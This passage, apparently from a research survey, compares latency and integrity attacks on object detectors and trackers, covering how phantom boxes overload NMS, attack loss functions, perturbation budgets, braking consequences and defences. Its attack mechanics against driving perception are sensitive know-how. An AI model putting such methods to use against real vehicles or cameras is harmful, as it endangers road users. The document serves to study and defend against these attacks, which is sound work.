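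Many of the phantoms in these tests were chairs, umbrellas and other objects that a driving system could discard before tracking. Gu and colleagues did not test an attack that creates only phantom road users. They also tested a limit on the number of detections that enter the tracker. For RT-DETR, a limit of ten reduced the slowdown from 8 percent to 1 percent, but it let through only 42 percent of the detections on clean frames.

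## Where a wrong answer ends and a late answer begins

Researchers design latency attacks to slow a system down, but most of these attacks also make its output less accurate. In an extreme case, SlowTrack lowered MOTA, a standard accuracy score for trackers, from 57.19 to 1.08, according to Gu and colleagues' September 2026 survey of latency attacks. SlowTrack makes a system's answers both late and wrong, so it isn't obvious that it and an integrity attack such as TOG are different kinds of attack.

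### How NIST and the latency survey define the terms

Gu and colleagues build on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that keeps other users or processes from getting "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes the system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that suit the attacker.

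Some taxonomies of attacks treat availability and integrity as separate goals. They place attacks that raise energy use or latency under availability, and evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a trained model misjudges it, under integrity. A latency attack on a detector fits this division awkwardly because it aims at availability but alters the input image as an evasion attack does.

Availability in this taxonomy covers more than speed. In a 2008 attack, researchers added spam full of ordinary words to the training data of a spam filter, which then blocked more legitimate mail. The filter worked as fast as before, but Vassilev and colleagues count this as an availability attack because it made the whole filter useless. They count poisoning that changes the answers to only a few chosen inputs as an integrity violation. The two cases differ in how many answers are wrong, and neither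 involves a late answer. By the same reasoning, a universal perturbation that removed every detection from every frame could count as an availability attack, although the taxonomy places evasion under integrity.

According to Gu and colleagues, integrity attacks aim to change the model's output, and availability attacks "aim to degrade its usefulness or serviceability". These definitions overlap, since a wrong output also makes the model less useful. They define a latency attack more precisely, as an availability attack that works by increasing the amount of computation required.

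### Goal, property and mechanism

Researchers sort attacks by at least three different tests, often without saying which one they used. One test is the attacker's goal, and Gu and colleagues use it in both of their definitions. The goal isn't visible in an altered image, so the best evidence for it is the loss the attacker minimised.

Another test asks which property of the system failed. Shapira and colleagues define integrity as the correctness of the predictions and availability as uninterrupted access to the system. An evaluator can check the two separately for every frame, which gives four possible results:

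| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Output correct | normal operation | only availability fails |
| Output wrong | only integrity fails | both fail |

An attack's result can differ from its goal. The Phantom Sponges perturbation meant to delay YOLOv5 instead removed most detections from YOLOv3 and YOLOv4.

The remaining test is the mechanism, where Gu and colleagues distinguish the bottleneck, the step that needs more computation, from the delivery channel, the attacker's way of reaching it. An attacker can overload NMS by altering an image, using a projector, or tampering with the training data or stored weights. In one attack they describe, flipping 31 bits of a detector's weights raised its latency about twentyfold. Knowing the bottleneck isn't enough to tell whether the output is wrong, late or both.

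### The case for two separate kinds

The claim that integrity attacks and latency attacks are distinct rests on four premises:

1. Integrity attackers want a wrong output, and latency attackers want a late one.
2. Each effect can occur without the other.
3. The two effects have different mechanisms.
4. A correct output that arrives late does a different kind of harm from a wrong output.

The conclusion is that every attack belongs to one kind or the other.

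The premise about goals is true by definition. Wrong outputs without delay are easy to find, because an attack that hides objects gives NMS fewer boxes to process, but a detector that is late and otherwise unaffected is much harder to find. The premises about mechanism and harm also need testing.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. The premises support a distinction between two kinds of failure, but they don't show that each attack causes only one. An attacker may want both effects, and one perturbation may cause both.

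### Daedalus, an attack that changed category

NMS identifies duplicates by their overlap, so an attacker can defeat it by making the boxes smaller. Suppose two boxes on a car are 100 by 100 pixels, with centres 20 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS removes the one with the lower score. If an attack shrinks both to 15 by 15 pixels around the same centres, they no longer overlap, and NMS keeps both.

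Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, built an attack on this idea three years before Phantom Sponges. They compared three losses, each averaged over all boxes i of the attacked classes:

f₁ = (cᵢ − 1)² + average IoU of box i with the other boxes

f₂ = (cᵢ − 1)² + aᵢ² + average of 1/dᵢⱼ² over the other boxes j

f₃ = (cᵢ − 1)² + aᵢ²

Here cᵢ is the box's confidence (objectness times its highest class score), aᵢ is the share of the image it covers, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of two boxes. All three losses push the confidence towards 1 so the boxes pass the threshold. To reduce overlap, f₁ penalises it directly, f₂ shrinks the boxes and moves them apart, and f₃ only shrinks them.

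The simplest loss, f₃, worked best. In a test on ten COCO images, the attack took about 1,340 seconds per image with f₃ and 2,380 with f₁. When Wang and colleagues required the loss to fall by 70 percent from its starting value, the attack succeeded on seven of the ten images with f₃, four with f₂ and two with f₁.

f₃ initially puts far more weight on confidence than on box size, despite the attack's reputation for shrinking boxes. In a 416-by-416-pixel input, a 100-by-100-pixel box with a confidence of 0.6 adds 0.16 to the loss through its confidence and only 0.003 through its size. The size term exceeds the confidence term only when the confidence passes 0.94.

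The main target, YOLOv3, reported 812 boxes on 100 clean COCO images and 286,469 on the attacked versions, an increase from about 8 to 2,900 per image. At least 90 percent of the reported boxes were false even at the weakest setting, and up to 99.9 percent were false at stronger ones. The detector's mAP fell from between 45 and 59 percent to at most 17.8 percent, and to zero at all but the two weakest settings. The attack also defeated soft-NMS, a variant of NMS that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them.

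Wang and colleagues then optimised a single altered image against YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together, and it produced large numbers of boxes on all three. They also printed the perturbation as a poster. The largest version worked from up to 1.8 metres away and up to 19.5 degrees to either side. In their example, a storage cabinet uses a camera to register its contents, and the poster caused it to record items that were not there.

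The Daedalus paper measures the share of false boxes, the mAP and the size of the perturbation, but not time. It distinguishes Daedalus from earlier attacks because the attack disables NMS, not because it slows the detector. Daedalus is an integrity attack by its goal and its measured effects.

Later papers classed Daedalus as a latency attack. Chen and colleagues discuss it as earlier work on latency attacks and compare Overload with it. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a paper on defending detectors against such attacks, lists Daedalus under "Latency Attacks" as the pioneering work on the weakness of NMS. Gu and colleagues more carefully describe it as an NMS failure "framed as an integrity attack".

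The new label is based on Daedalus's mechanism, and even the mechanism fits it only partly. Daedalus's new idea was to shrink the boxes, which helps them survive NMS, but their survival can at most double the time NMS takes. Any large delay would have to come from the confidence term, which increases the number of boxes that enter NMS. That number is also limited, because YOLOv3 produces only 10,647 candidates at this input size. In the Overload experiments, a similar number of boxes added about 10 milliseconds (ms) on a small Jetson computer. Daedalus therefore severely damages the output but probably causes only a mild delay on comparable hardware.

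### What Phantom Sponges preserves

Shapira and colleagues' claim that Phantom Sponges preserves the original detections holds only for recall against the clean image, a measure that doesn't count false boxes.

Suppose a detector finds 10 objects in a clean frame. Under attack, it finds 8 of them and adds 292 phantom boxes, bringing the total to 300, the default Ultralytics limit. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is 8/300, or less than 3 percent. The rest of the system receives all 300 boxes with no labels showing which are real. The output is wrong as well as late, even though the attacker wanted only the delay.

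The attack's loss has an adjustable weight on keeping the original objects. With a weight of 0.3, 13,800 boxes reached NMS and 56 percent of the original objects remained. When Shapira and colleagues raised the weight too far, the optimisation returned an empty perturbation, which added no phantoms and caused no delay. The attacker could adjust how many original objects were lost but could not cause a delay without losing some.

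They argue that keeping the real objects lets the attack go unnoticed for longer. Xia and colleagues think existing latency attacks are easy to identify because phantom boxes disrupt the original detections. Both arguments depend on a defender watching the real objects. But a car under attack can't calculate this kind of recall, because it doesn't have the clean frame. Its software can count the boxes that enter NMS, though, and an increase from 80 to 9,000 is easy to notice.

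Some other networks can be slowed down without giving a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues describe DeSparsify, an attack on image classifiers that normally save work by ignoring unimportant parts of a picture. The attack forces them to process everything, which raises computation by 44 to 100 percent while preserving the original classification. It is harder to slow a detector with NMS without changing its answer, because the extra work comes from extra boxes, many of which end up in the output.

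### Overload and the number of phantoms

Chen and colleagues write that Overload can "in spirit" be seen as a variant of the object-creating attack, but they consider the purposes fundamentally different. An object-creating attack produces a particular kind of object so that the system makes a wrong decision, whereas a latency attack produces as many objects as possible, almost regardless of what they are.

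Attacks that aim to cause wrong detections and attacks that aim to cause late ones have different goals but share a mechanism, since both raise the confidence of candidate boxes. Their effects also overlap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that latency attacks indirectly cause wrong predictions, and in their comparison the latency attack Overload reduced the detector's mAP to practically zero.

The main difference between an attack that only causes wrong detections and one that also delays them is the number of phantom objects. One phantom pedestrian in front of a car may be enough to make it brake, but one extra box adds no measurable time to non-maximum suppression (NMS). An attacker can cause a delay by adding thousands of boxes, and the number needed depends on the computer. The same picture can therefore cause only wrong detections on a fast machine, but both wrong and late detections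 on a slow one.

*Latency NMS Attacks*, the EVADE re-test, included Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload, according to Gu and colleagues. It found that latency attacks cause limited delay in realistic deployments. If that is right but the phantom boxes remain, a latency attack is in practice an object-creating attack.

### Thousands of boxes on one car

A purer latency attack would slow the detector without changing its output. Suppose a picture contains one car, and an attacker makes 10,000 candidates propose exactly the same correct box for it. NMS keeps the highest-scoring one and removes the other 9,999, so the detector reports one car in the right place, as it did before the attack.

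Whether this takes longer depends on whether NMS deletes duplicates as it goes or calculates all the overlaps first, as the usual GPU version does. The table shows the number of comparisons, counting each pair once.

| Boxes reaching NMS | Boxes reported | Comparisons if NMS deletes as it goes | Comparisons if NMS calculates all pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 identical | 1 | 19 | 190 |
| 10,000 identical | 1 | 9,999 | 49,995,000 |
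| 10,000 without any overlap | 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 49,995,000 |

With the all-pairs version, the attack multiplies the number of comparisons by about 263,000 without changing the output, so the picture works as a latency attack. The same picture causes little delay with the other version, because the comparisons grow only in proportion to the number of boxes.

Measurements by Chen and colleagues support the all-pairs case. Besides timing identical artificial boxes, they ran attacked photos through NMS at different overlap limits. When NMS removed every box that touched a higher-scoring one, 550 boxes survived and the median image took 200 ms. When it removed none, 24,381 boxes survived, more than forty times as many, but the median time rose by less than a quarter, to 245 ms.

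The thought experiment shows that a detector can be late and still correct, as the second premise requires. Such an attack would be difficult in practice on a grid-based detector. In YOLOv3, the centre of each box must lie in the grid cell that proposes it, so distant cells can't propose a box on the car. By a rough calculation, if the car fills 200 by 200 pixels of a 640-by-640-pixel image, about 1,500 of the 25,200 candidates could overlap its box enough for NMS to remove them. That is too few to cause a noticeable delay on the Jetson. The attacker would need a much larger object or a scene crowded with real objects.

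### A correct box that arrives too late

The remaining premise is that lateness does a different kind of harm from error. Gu and colleagues point out that a car that perceives a pedestrian one second late may in effect not have perceived the pedestrian in time to act. They measure this with slack:

S = d − f

where d is the deadline and f is the time at which the result is ready. If S is negative, the answer is too late.

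Overload raised the median time per image on the Jetson from about 16 to 218 ms. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car travels 0.3 metres in 16 ms and 4.4 metres in 218 ms. If it then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 25 metres to stop. The table shows the outcome for obstacles that first become visible at different distances, ignoring all other delays in the system.

| Distance to obstacle | Deadline for stopping in time | Result after 16 ms | Result after 218 ms | No detection |
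|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 500 ms | stops | stops | hits at 20 m/s |
| 27 m | 100 ms | stops | hits at 6.1 m/s | hits at 20 m/s |
| 24 m | already passed | hits at 4.6 m/s | hits at 9.3 m/s | hits at 20 m/s |

When the obstacle appears 35 metres away, the attack reduces the slack but causes no accident. At 27 metres, the slack falls from 84 to −118 ms and the car hits the obstacle. Even then, a late detection is better than none, because the car has lost most of its speed by the time it hits. The delay causes a collision only if the obstacle appears between about 25 and 29 metres away.

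An integrity attack can cause the same delay. If an attacker hides the obstacle for six frames of 30 fps video, the detector finds it 200 ms late. The car then brakes at the same point as it would under Overload, although every frame took the normal time to process.

A late answer can also become a wrong one because the scene keeps changing. Suppose a pedestrian half a metre wide walks past a fixed surveillance camera at 1.5 metres per second. After 16 ms, a box that fitted the pedestrian perfectly in the original frame still overlaps the new position with an IoU of 0.91. After 218 ms the IoU is 0.21, well below the usual requirement of 0.5. An evaluator would count the box that arrives after 218 ms as correct when comparing it with the original frame, but as misplaced when comparing it with the scene at the moment it arrives.

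A late detection differs from a wrong one when an evaluator looks at a single frame, but the two can have the same consequences in a moving system. How similar those consequences are depends on how fast the scene changes, how much time the system has to spare, and what it does while it waits for the detection.

### Where the distinction helps

The most useful way to describe a threat is by the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a car to brake for no reason needs one convincing phantom in the right place, and the speed of the car's computer hardly matters. An attacker who wants to delay the car's detections can put phantoms almost anywhere, but needs thousands of them and has to know how the computer runs NMS and how much delay the system can tolerate.

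For monitoring, the property that fails is a better guide than the attack's intended effect. A system needs both a timer and an accuracy check, because an attack can hide a pedestrian without causing a delay, or cause a delay while leaving the detections intact. A third check, counting the boxes that enter NMS, would reveal Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and the 10,000 identical boxes, regardless of their intended effect, but probably not a single phantom.

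The choice of defence depends mainly on how the attack works. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on what enters a step from limits on what leaves it. In the EVADE re-test, lowering the cap on boxes leaving NMS from 300 to 10 reduced the box count under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. This protects the tracker from receiving too many new boxes in each frame but does not speed up NMS.

Limiting the number of boxes that enter NMS bounds its running time, but Chen and colleagues warn that a strict limit may make the detector miss real objects. A time limit can also cause missed objects. They note that some systems process images in batches and skip the rest of a batch when time runs out, which leaves those images with no detections. Such defences keep the system on schedule by turning late answers into missing ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the car does when a frame has no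 result, such as slowing down or reusing the boxes from the previous frame.

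## Measuring the size of a perturbation

The same attack can be harmless or severe depending on how much of the picture the attacker may change, a limit called the perturbation budget. A reported delay or number of missed objects is therefore hard to interpret without that budget. Papers on wrong detections usually state it in different units from papers on late detections, and some papers confuse the units.

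### What each measure allows

A colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. Detection software usually divides them by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and one intensity level equals 1/255. If δᵢ is the change to value i, the two most common measures are

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √( Σ δᵢ² )

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to 8 levels. An L2 budget limits the total change, so the attacker can make a faint change everywhere or a strong change in a small area. L0, a less common measure, counts the pixels that change but doesn't limit how strongly they change.

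We can compare two alterations of a 640 by 640 pixel image. One shifts every value by 8 levels, and the other turns a black 20 by 20 pixel square white.

| Measure | Faint shift everywhere | Black square turned white |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, in levels | 8 | 255 |
| L2, on the 0-to-1 scale | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| L0, in pixels | 409,600 | 400 |

The L2 sizes are almost equal, although most people would overlook the shift and notice the square at once.

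The norm also determines the projection step in PGD. Under an L-infinity budget, PGD cuts back only the changes that exceed the limit. Under an L2 budget, it shrinks all changes by the same factor. For example, if a perturbation has an L2 size of 140 and the budget is 70, PGD halves every change, so the largest changes remain the largest.

Researchers usually measure a patch by its area, which they give in pixels, as a share of the object, or as the width of the print. Area doesn't account for colour or contrast, and area in pixels changes with the viewpoint, since a print at half the distance covers about four times as many pixels.

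None of these measures reflects how a person sees the change. Adding 8 levels to every value makes a picture slightly brighter, while adding 8 to a random half of the values and subtracting 8 from the rest makes it grainy, yet all three norms are the same for both changes. Perceptual distances are designed to reflect such differences. The best known, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), is the distance between the internal features that an image classifier computes for the two pictures, and is 0 if they are identical. An older measure, SSIM (structural similarity), compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and is 1 for identical pictures.

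LPIPS is harder than a norm to use as a perturbation budget, because no simple formula brings an altered image back within a given LPIPS distance of the original. Researchers therefore tend to measure LPIPS after the attack. Its values also depend on which network computes the features.

### Which attacks use which measure

The table covers attacks from both families. "Penalty" means that the attacker's loss discourages large changes but does not forbid them.

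| Attack | Intended effect | Limit on the change | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | wrong output | number of rounds | up to 150 rounds of at most 0.5 levels |
| RAP | wrong output | signal-to-noise ratio | at least 30 decibels |
| UEA | wrong output | penalty | no fixed limit |
| TOG | wrong output | L-infinity | 8/255 |
| AFOG | wrong output | L-infinity | 8/255 |
| Encoder-attention attack | wrong output | L-infinity | 8/255 |
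| DPatch | wrong output | patch area | 40 by 40 pixels |
| Phantom Sponges | late output | L2 | 30 and 70 |
| Overload | late output | L2 | 15 |
| Enhanced Phantom Sponges | late output | L2 | 30 and 70 |
| Groundswell | late output | L2 | 70 |
| SlowTrack | late output | L2 penalty | average of about 0.021 |
| TrackFlood | late output | L-infinity | 8/255, with tests from 4/255 to 32/255 |

*Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) presents an enhanced version of Phantom Sponges that replaces the term for small boxes with one that directly penalises overlap. It also states the L2 constraint more explicitly than the original paper.

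Recent integrity attacks that alter the whole image mostly use L-infinity, while latency attacks mostly use L2, probably because many build on Phantom Sponges. Both patterns have exceptions. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) lists one integrity attack that changes only pixels along an object's outline and is measured by L0, and another that shifts boxes and is measured by L2 and SSIM. The black-box latency attack *Steal Now and Attack Later* uses L-infinity. Chen and colleagues group Daedalus with the L2 attacks but give no budget for it.

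### Converting one budget into another

If a picture has N values and none changes by more than ε, the sum of the squared changes is at most N·ε². This gives

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε · √N

A 640 × 640 colour image has 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 values. If an attack changes every value by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 size of √1,228,800 × 8/255 ≈ 34.8, which is the largest that budget allows.

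Dividing the L2 size by √N gives the root mean square change, a kind of average that gives large changes more weight. For an L2 size of 70, this is 70/1,108.5 = 0.063, or 16.1 levels.

This calculation works only if the papers used pictures of that size and the 0-to-1 scale. Chen and colleagues state the size, as do Xia and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues mention it only as an example, but their attack sent up to 19,500 candidates to NMS, more than the 10,647 that YOLOv5 would produce at the smaller common size of 416 by 416.

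None of the three papers states the pixel scale, but 0 to 255 would make no sense, because a budget of 70 would then mean a typical change of 0.06 levels, which would disappear when the picture was rounded to whole numbers. Measurements by Winter and colleagues also suggest a 0-to-1 scale. They ran Phantom Sponges with its budget of 70 on PASCAL VOC photos and found an average L2 size of 9,746 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 38 on the 0-to-1 scale. The figure is below 70 at least partly because VOC photos are smaller than 640 by 640.

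With these assumptions, the budgets line up as follows.

| Budget | Largest L2 size | Largest typical change (levels) | Largest change to one value (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 15 | 15 | 3.5 | 255 |
| L-infinity of 4/255 | 17.4 | 4 | 4 |
| L2 of 30 | 30 | 6.9 | 255 |
| L-infinity of 8/255 | 34.8 | 8 | 8 |
| L-infinity of 16/255 | 69.6 | 16 | 16 |
| L2 of 70 | 70 | 16.1 | 255 |
| L-infinity of 32/255 | 139.1 | 32 | 32 |

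In total size, the stronger setting of Phantom Sponges is close to 16/255, which is larger than the 8/255 usual for integrity attacks. Overload's budget is close to 4/255.

The two are similar only in the total amount of change. An L2 budget of 70 would allow the attacker to turn 4,900 values from black to white, enough for a square of 40 by 40 pixels, the size of DPatch. Phantom Sponges doesn't concentrate its changes that much, but in tests by Winter and colleagues its largest change to a single value averaged 90 levels, eleven times the limit of 8/255.

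What an L2 size means also depends on the size of the picture. An L2 size of 30 is a typical change of 6.9 levels at 640 by 640 pixels, but 14.7 levels at 300 by 300. Padding reduces the area that an attack can change. Gu and colleagues keep TrackFlood's changes out of the grey bars that letterboxing adds, because an attacker at the camera can't control those bars. A dashboard frame of 1280 by 720 pixels fills only 640 by 360 pixels of the detector's 640 by 640 input, so a limit of 8/255 allows an L2 size of 26.1 on that area, compared with 34.8 on the full input.

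### Where papers misread each other

Gu and colleagues explain their choice of L-infinity by calling it the convention in the literature on latency attacks, citing Phantom Sponges and Overload. Both papers describe L2 attacks, so they don't support that claim. L-infinity is still a reasonable choice, since it is common elsewhere and limits the change to every pixel.

SlowTrack reports an average L2 norm of about 0.021, which is not directly comparable with 8/255. The figure is also implausible if taken literally on the 0-to-1 scale. It would allow the attacker to change fewer than 30 pixel values in the whole image by 1/255 each, which is too few to create hundreds of phantom tracks.

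Ma and colleagues don't define the average, but they probably divided by the square root of the number of values. The figure would then be a typical change of 5.4 levels. Calculated the same way, their averages across tests for two earlier attacks would be 9.1 levels for Phantom Sponges and 5.9 for Overload, which are plausible. If this reading is right, SlowTrack's typical change is smaller than the 8 levels that TrackFlood's budget allows, although SlowTrack could change some individual values by much more.

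SlowTrack's formulas are inconsistent too. The general problem statement caps the change at ε, but the optimisation minimises the attack's loss plus a penalty, μ·‖x* − x‖₂, which does not enforce that cap. Here x* is the altered picture and μ is a weight.

Integrity papers have a similar problem with the symbol ε, which Winter and colleagues found had three different meanings in three attacks. In EBAD, ε is a strict L-infinity limit on the final image. In CAA, an attack that mislabels objects by exploiting which objects usually appear together, ε limits each step, so the total change can exceed ε. In OSFD, which distorts the features that detectors rely on, ε = 5 produced changes of up to 7 levels. At a nominal ε of 10, the largest change averaged 43.5 levels for CAA and was exactly 10 for EBAD.

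### Norms and visible damage

Winter and colleagues also measured how visible the perturbations were. The table gives averages over the VOC test images, with L2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack and setting | L-infinity (levels) | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| Phantom Sponges, ε = 70 | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 |
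| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |

L-infinity does not predict LPIPS well here. Phantom Sponges makes the largest change to any single pixel value, but EBAD at ε = 50 has nearly three times its LPIPS distance. L2 tracks LPIPS much more closely, and the two measures disagree only on the order of CAA at ε = 30 and Phantom Sponges. Winter and colleagues therefore suggest that L2 may be the better limit for attacks that are meant to stay invisible, which would favour the latency papers' practice of limiting L2.

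Their most striking example against L-infinity is less convincing. OSFD has the lowest L-infinity size in their test, 7 levels, but an LPIPS distance of 0.20 and an L2 size of 8,256 when computed on YOLOv3. The L-infinity and L2 sizes can't both come from the same version of a picture. Even if every value changed by 7 levels, an L2 size of 8,256 would require about 1.4 million values, and a colour photo of 500 by 500 pixels, the largest size in VOC, has 750,000. OSFD resizes images, and Winter and colleagues measured L-infinity at the attack's own resolution but L2 and LPIPS after returning the picture to its original size. The L2 and LPIPS figures therefore probably include blur from the resizing.

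They judge informally, from looking at the pictures and without testing viewers, that people can hardly see a perturbation with an LPIPS below 0.2 and that distances above 0.3 come with visible artefacts. Phantom Sponges falls between these thresholds at 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across images, although it adds the same pattern to every image. A busy street can hide a pattern that would stand out against a clear sky.

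Xia and colleagues describe an image altered by Groundswell, with the same nominal budget of 70, as virtually indistinguishable from the original. That may be true for some scenes, but Groundswell leaves a band across the middle of the image untouched. If it uses the whole budget on the remaining 60 percent, the typical change there is 20.8 levels, rather than the 16.1 it would be if spread over the whole image.

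### How the budget can decide the conclusion

The choice of budget strongly affects the results of TrackFlood, which delays a system by flooding its tracker with phantom objects. Gu and colleagues trained a separate universal perturbation for each of four L-infinity budgets. The table gives how many times longer detection and tracking took than on clean frames, with the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond (ms) deadline in brackets.

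| Detector | Tracker | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.02 (0%) | 1.47 (0%) | 2.59 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 1.00 (0%) | 2.11 (0%) | 4.37 (17%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.01 (0%) | 1.18 (0%) | 3.08 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.01 (0%) | 1.37 (0%) | 5.17 (69%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.00 (0%) | 1.09 (0%) | 1.41 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) |
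| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.01 (0%) | 1.11 (0%) | 1.51 (14%) | 2.19 (78%) |

A researcher who tested only 4/255 would conclude that the attack doesn't work. At 8/255, the system slows down but meets every deadline in the table, and at 32/255, YOLOv10 with OC-SORT misses all of them.

The paper's headline figures slightly exaggerate the contrast between the two budgets, because they compare 1.47 for ByteTrack at the lower budget with 13.54 for OC-SORT at the higher one. For the same tracker, raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 increases the factor from 1.47 to 6.90 for ByteTrack and from 2.11 to 13.54 for OC-SORT. Both trackers go from missing no deadlines to missing many.

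Delay rises unevenly with the perturbation budget. Doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 raised YOLO26's detections per frame only from 88.3 to 98.2, which added almost no delay, but raised YOLOv10's from 65.1 to 238.1.

The choice of tracker also affects how many deadlines are missed. Running after RT-DETR with its camera-motion correction switched on, BOT-SORT missed 70 percent of deadlines even at 4/255, where the attack had almost no effect. Those misses come from the slow, fixed correction step rather than the perturbation.

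Small factors in this table are uncertain. Gu and colleagues ran RT-DETR with ByteTrack at 8/255 in four sets of measurements, with different frames or a different trained perturbation, and got factors of 1.09, 1.22, 1.05 and 1.08. The difference between 1.09 and 1.11 in the table is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the factor of 1.90 at 32/255 is well outside the range of those four results.

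A larger budget doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, because the optimiser may fail to use it. Schoof and colleagues ran the original Phantom Sponges on the small YOLOv5 with several weightings of its loss. With one weighting, raising the L2 budget from 30 to 70 increased NMS time from 1.9 to 7.5 ms. With another, 6,549 candidates reached NMS at the smaller budget but only 107 at the larger one, about as many as for a clean image. In this last case, the optimiser had apparently returned a nearly empty perturbation, as it had in some tests by Shapira and colleagues.

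### Random noise at the same budget

An attack might slow a detector because its optimised pattern creates phantom detections, or because any perturbation of that size would confuse the detector. To tell these apart, researchers add random noise with the same size limit and compare the results.

In their work on Phantom Sponges, Shapira and colleagues tested noise made of randomly coloured pixels. The noise did not slow the detector and slightly reduced the time spent on non-maximum suppression, probably because it lowered some confidence scores, so fewer boxes passed the threshold.

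The control for TrackFlood is much smaller. Gu and colleagues used two kinds of noise at 8/255. In one, each pixel value changes by a random amount within the allowed range. In the other, each value moves up or down at random by exactly 8 levels. Across six frames, YOLOv10 found an average of 7.5 objects per frame in the clean images, 7.3 and 7.7 with the two kinds of noise, and 10.5 under the optimised attack. They call this result indicative only. They drew each kind of noise once and counted boxes without measuring time.

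Random noise that moves every pixel value by 8 levels has the same L-infinity limit as noise drawn evenly from the range of -8 to 8 levels, but a larger L2 size. For a full 640 by 640 RGB image with values scaled from 0 to 1, the L2 sizes are 34.8 and about 20.1. The stronger noise is the fairer control for PGD with sign steps, which tends to push many values to the edge of the budget.

Comparing an attack with random noise can show that the perturbation's pattern matters, but not that the attacker needed a loss designed for delay. The natural control for the loss is an integrity attack with the same budget, such as TOG's object-creating attack, timed on the same computer. The closest published test is Overload's comparison of loss functions, in which a loss similar to TOG's caused far less delay than one designed for delay.

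### Whether a small budget matters if the attacker need not hide

Keeping perturbations small can seem unnecessary. TrackFlood requires an attacker who can alter pixels between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver. An attacker with that access could replace the whole frame, and in a driverless car nobody is watching the video to notice the change. Attackers who lack it can use a printed patch or a projected image, which are visible anyway.

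Visible attacks can also be stronger. When Ma and colleagues turned SlowTrack into a patch, the added processing time rose from 50.9 to 82.3 times the clean time. They attribute the rise to stronger changes, which let the attacker create confident boxes in exact positions. The test was digital and preliminary, and they left the choice of patch size and location to later work. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports that a physical attack caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds in recordings from a moving vehicle, with 1,918 tracks in the tracker's memory. The tracker accounted for 99 percent of the delay.

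A perturbation budget is useful even when the attacker doesn't need to hide. It gives researchers a common limit under which to compare attacks and defences. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 32/255, so an attack that succeeds within the smaller budget proves that a less restricted attacker could succeed too. But a weak result within the smaller budget doesn't show that a less restricted attack would also be weak. TrackFlood's modest delays at 8/255 are therefore no evidence that a system is safe from a patch, as the results at 32/255 already suggest.

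Invisibility also has some practical value. Xia and colleagues propose printing the perturbation on a transparent sticker for the camera lens, and an owner is less likely to notice a faint sticker than a bright one. Counting the boxes that enter NMS would still reveal the attack.

More seriously, none of these norms measures how well a perturbation withstands changes to the image before detection. Schoof and colleagues stretched or squeezed the height of attacked images by a random factor before detection. On the small YOLOv5, with an L2 budget of 70, the number of candidates reaching NMS fell from 11,972 to 1,435 when the factor was between 0.8 and 0.95, and to 163 when it was between 0.65 and 0.8. AFOG was similarly fragile when Winter and colleagues tested it on DETR with a budget of 30 levels. It lowered mAP to 13.2 percent at the resolution used for the attack, but mAP recovered to 66.6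 percent when they returned the image to its original size.

Schoof and colleagues chose a random factor so that an attacker couldn't train a new perturbation against a fixed factor. But attackers who print patches already train them to withstand random changes in size and angle, and the same method might defeat this defence. A perturbation trained that way could have the same L2 size as the one that failed.

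## Measuring the harm: accuracy, box counts and time

The harm an attack does has to be measured separately from how much of the image the attacker changed. Papers on wrong detections usually measure it by comparing the reported boxes with the true ones. Papers on late detections mostly count boxes and time the detector. Each approach can miss serious harm of the kind the other measures.

### Measures of wrong output

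The most common measure is the fall in mAP, which shows that a detector got worse but not what kind of errors it made. As a control, Na and colleagues pasted patches of random noise onto snacks, and YOLOv5's mAP fell from 99.6 to 65.9 percent. Only 0.1 percent of the objects took on the target label, while about 34 percent went undetected, presumably because the patch covered part of them. Judged by mAP alone, the noise could be mistaken for a moderately successful mislabelling attack.

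Some papers report separate success rates for hiding, creating and mislabelling objects, but these rates are hard to compare across papers because each paper defines success for itself. Nguyen and colleagues describe one hiding attack for which an image counts as a success only if every box in it disappears. Winter and colleagues note that EBAD, a mislabelling attack, succeeds if only one chosen object receives the target label, in a box that overlaps the object with an IoU above 0.3.

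How well an attack hides objects can be measured in several ways. The false negative rate is the share of real objects that the detector misses, or 1 minus recall. The "image-level blind degree" is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object. If an attack hides nine of the ten objects in every image, the false negative rate is 90 percent, but the image-level blind degree is 100 percent, the same as if the attack had hidden nothing.

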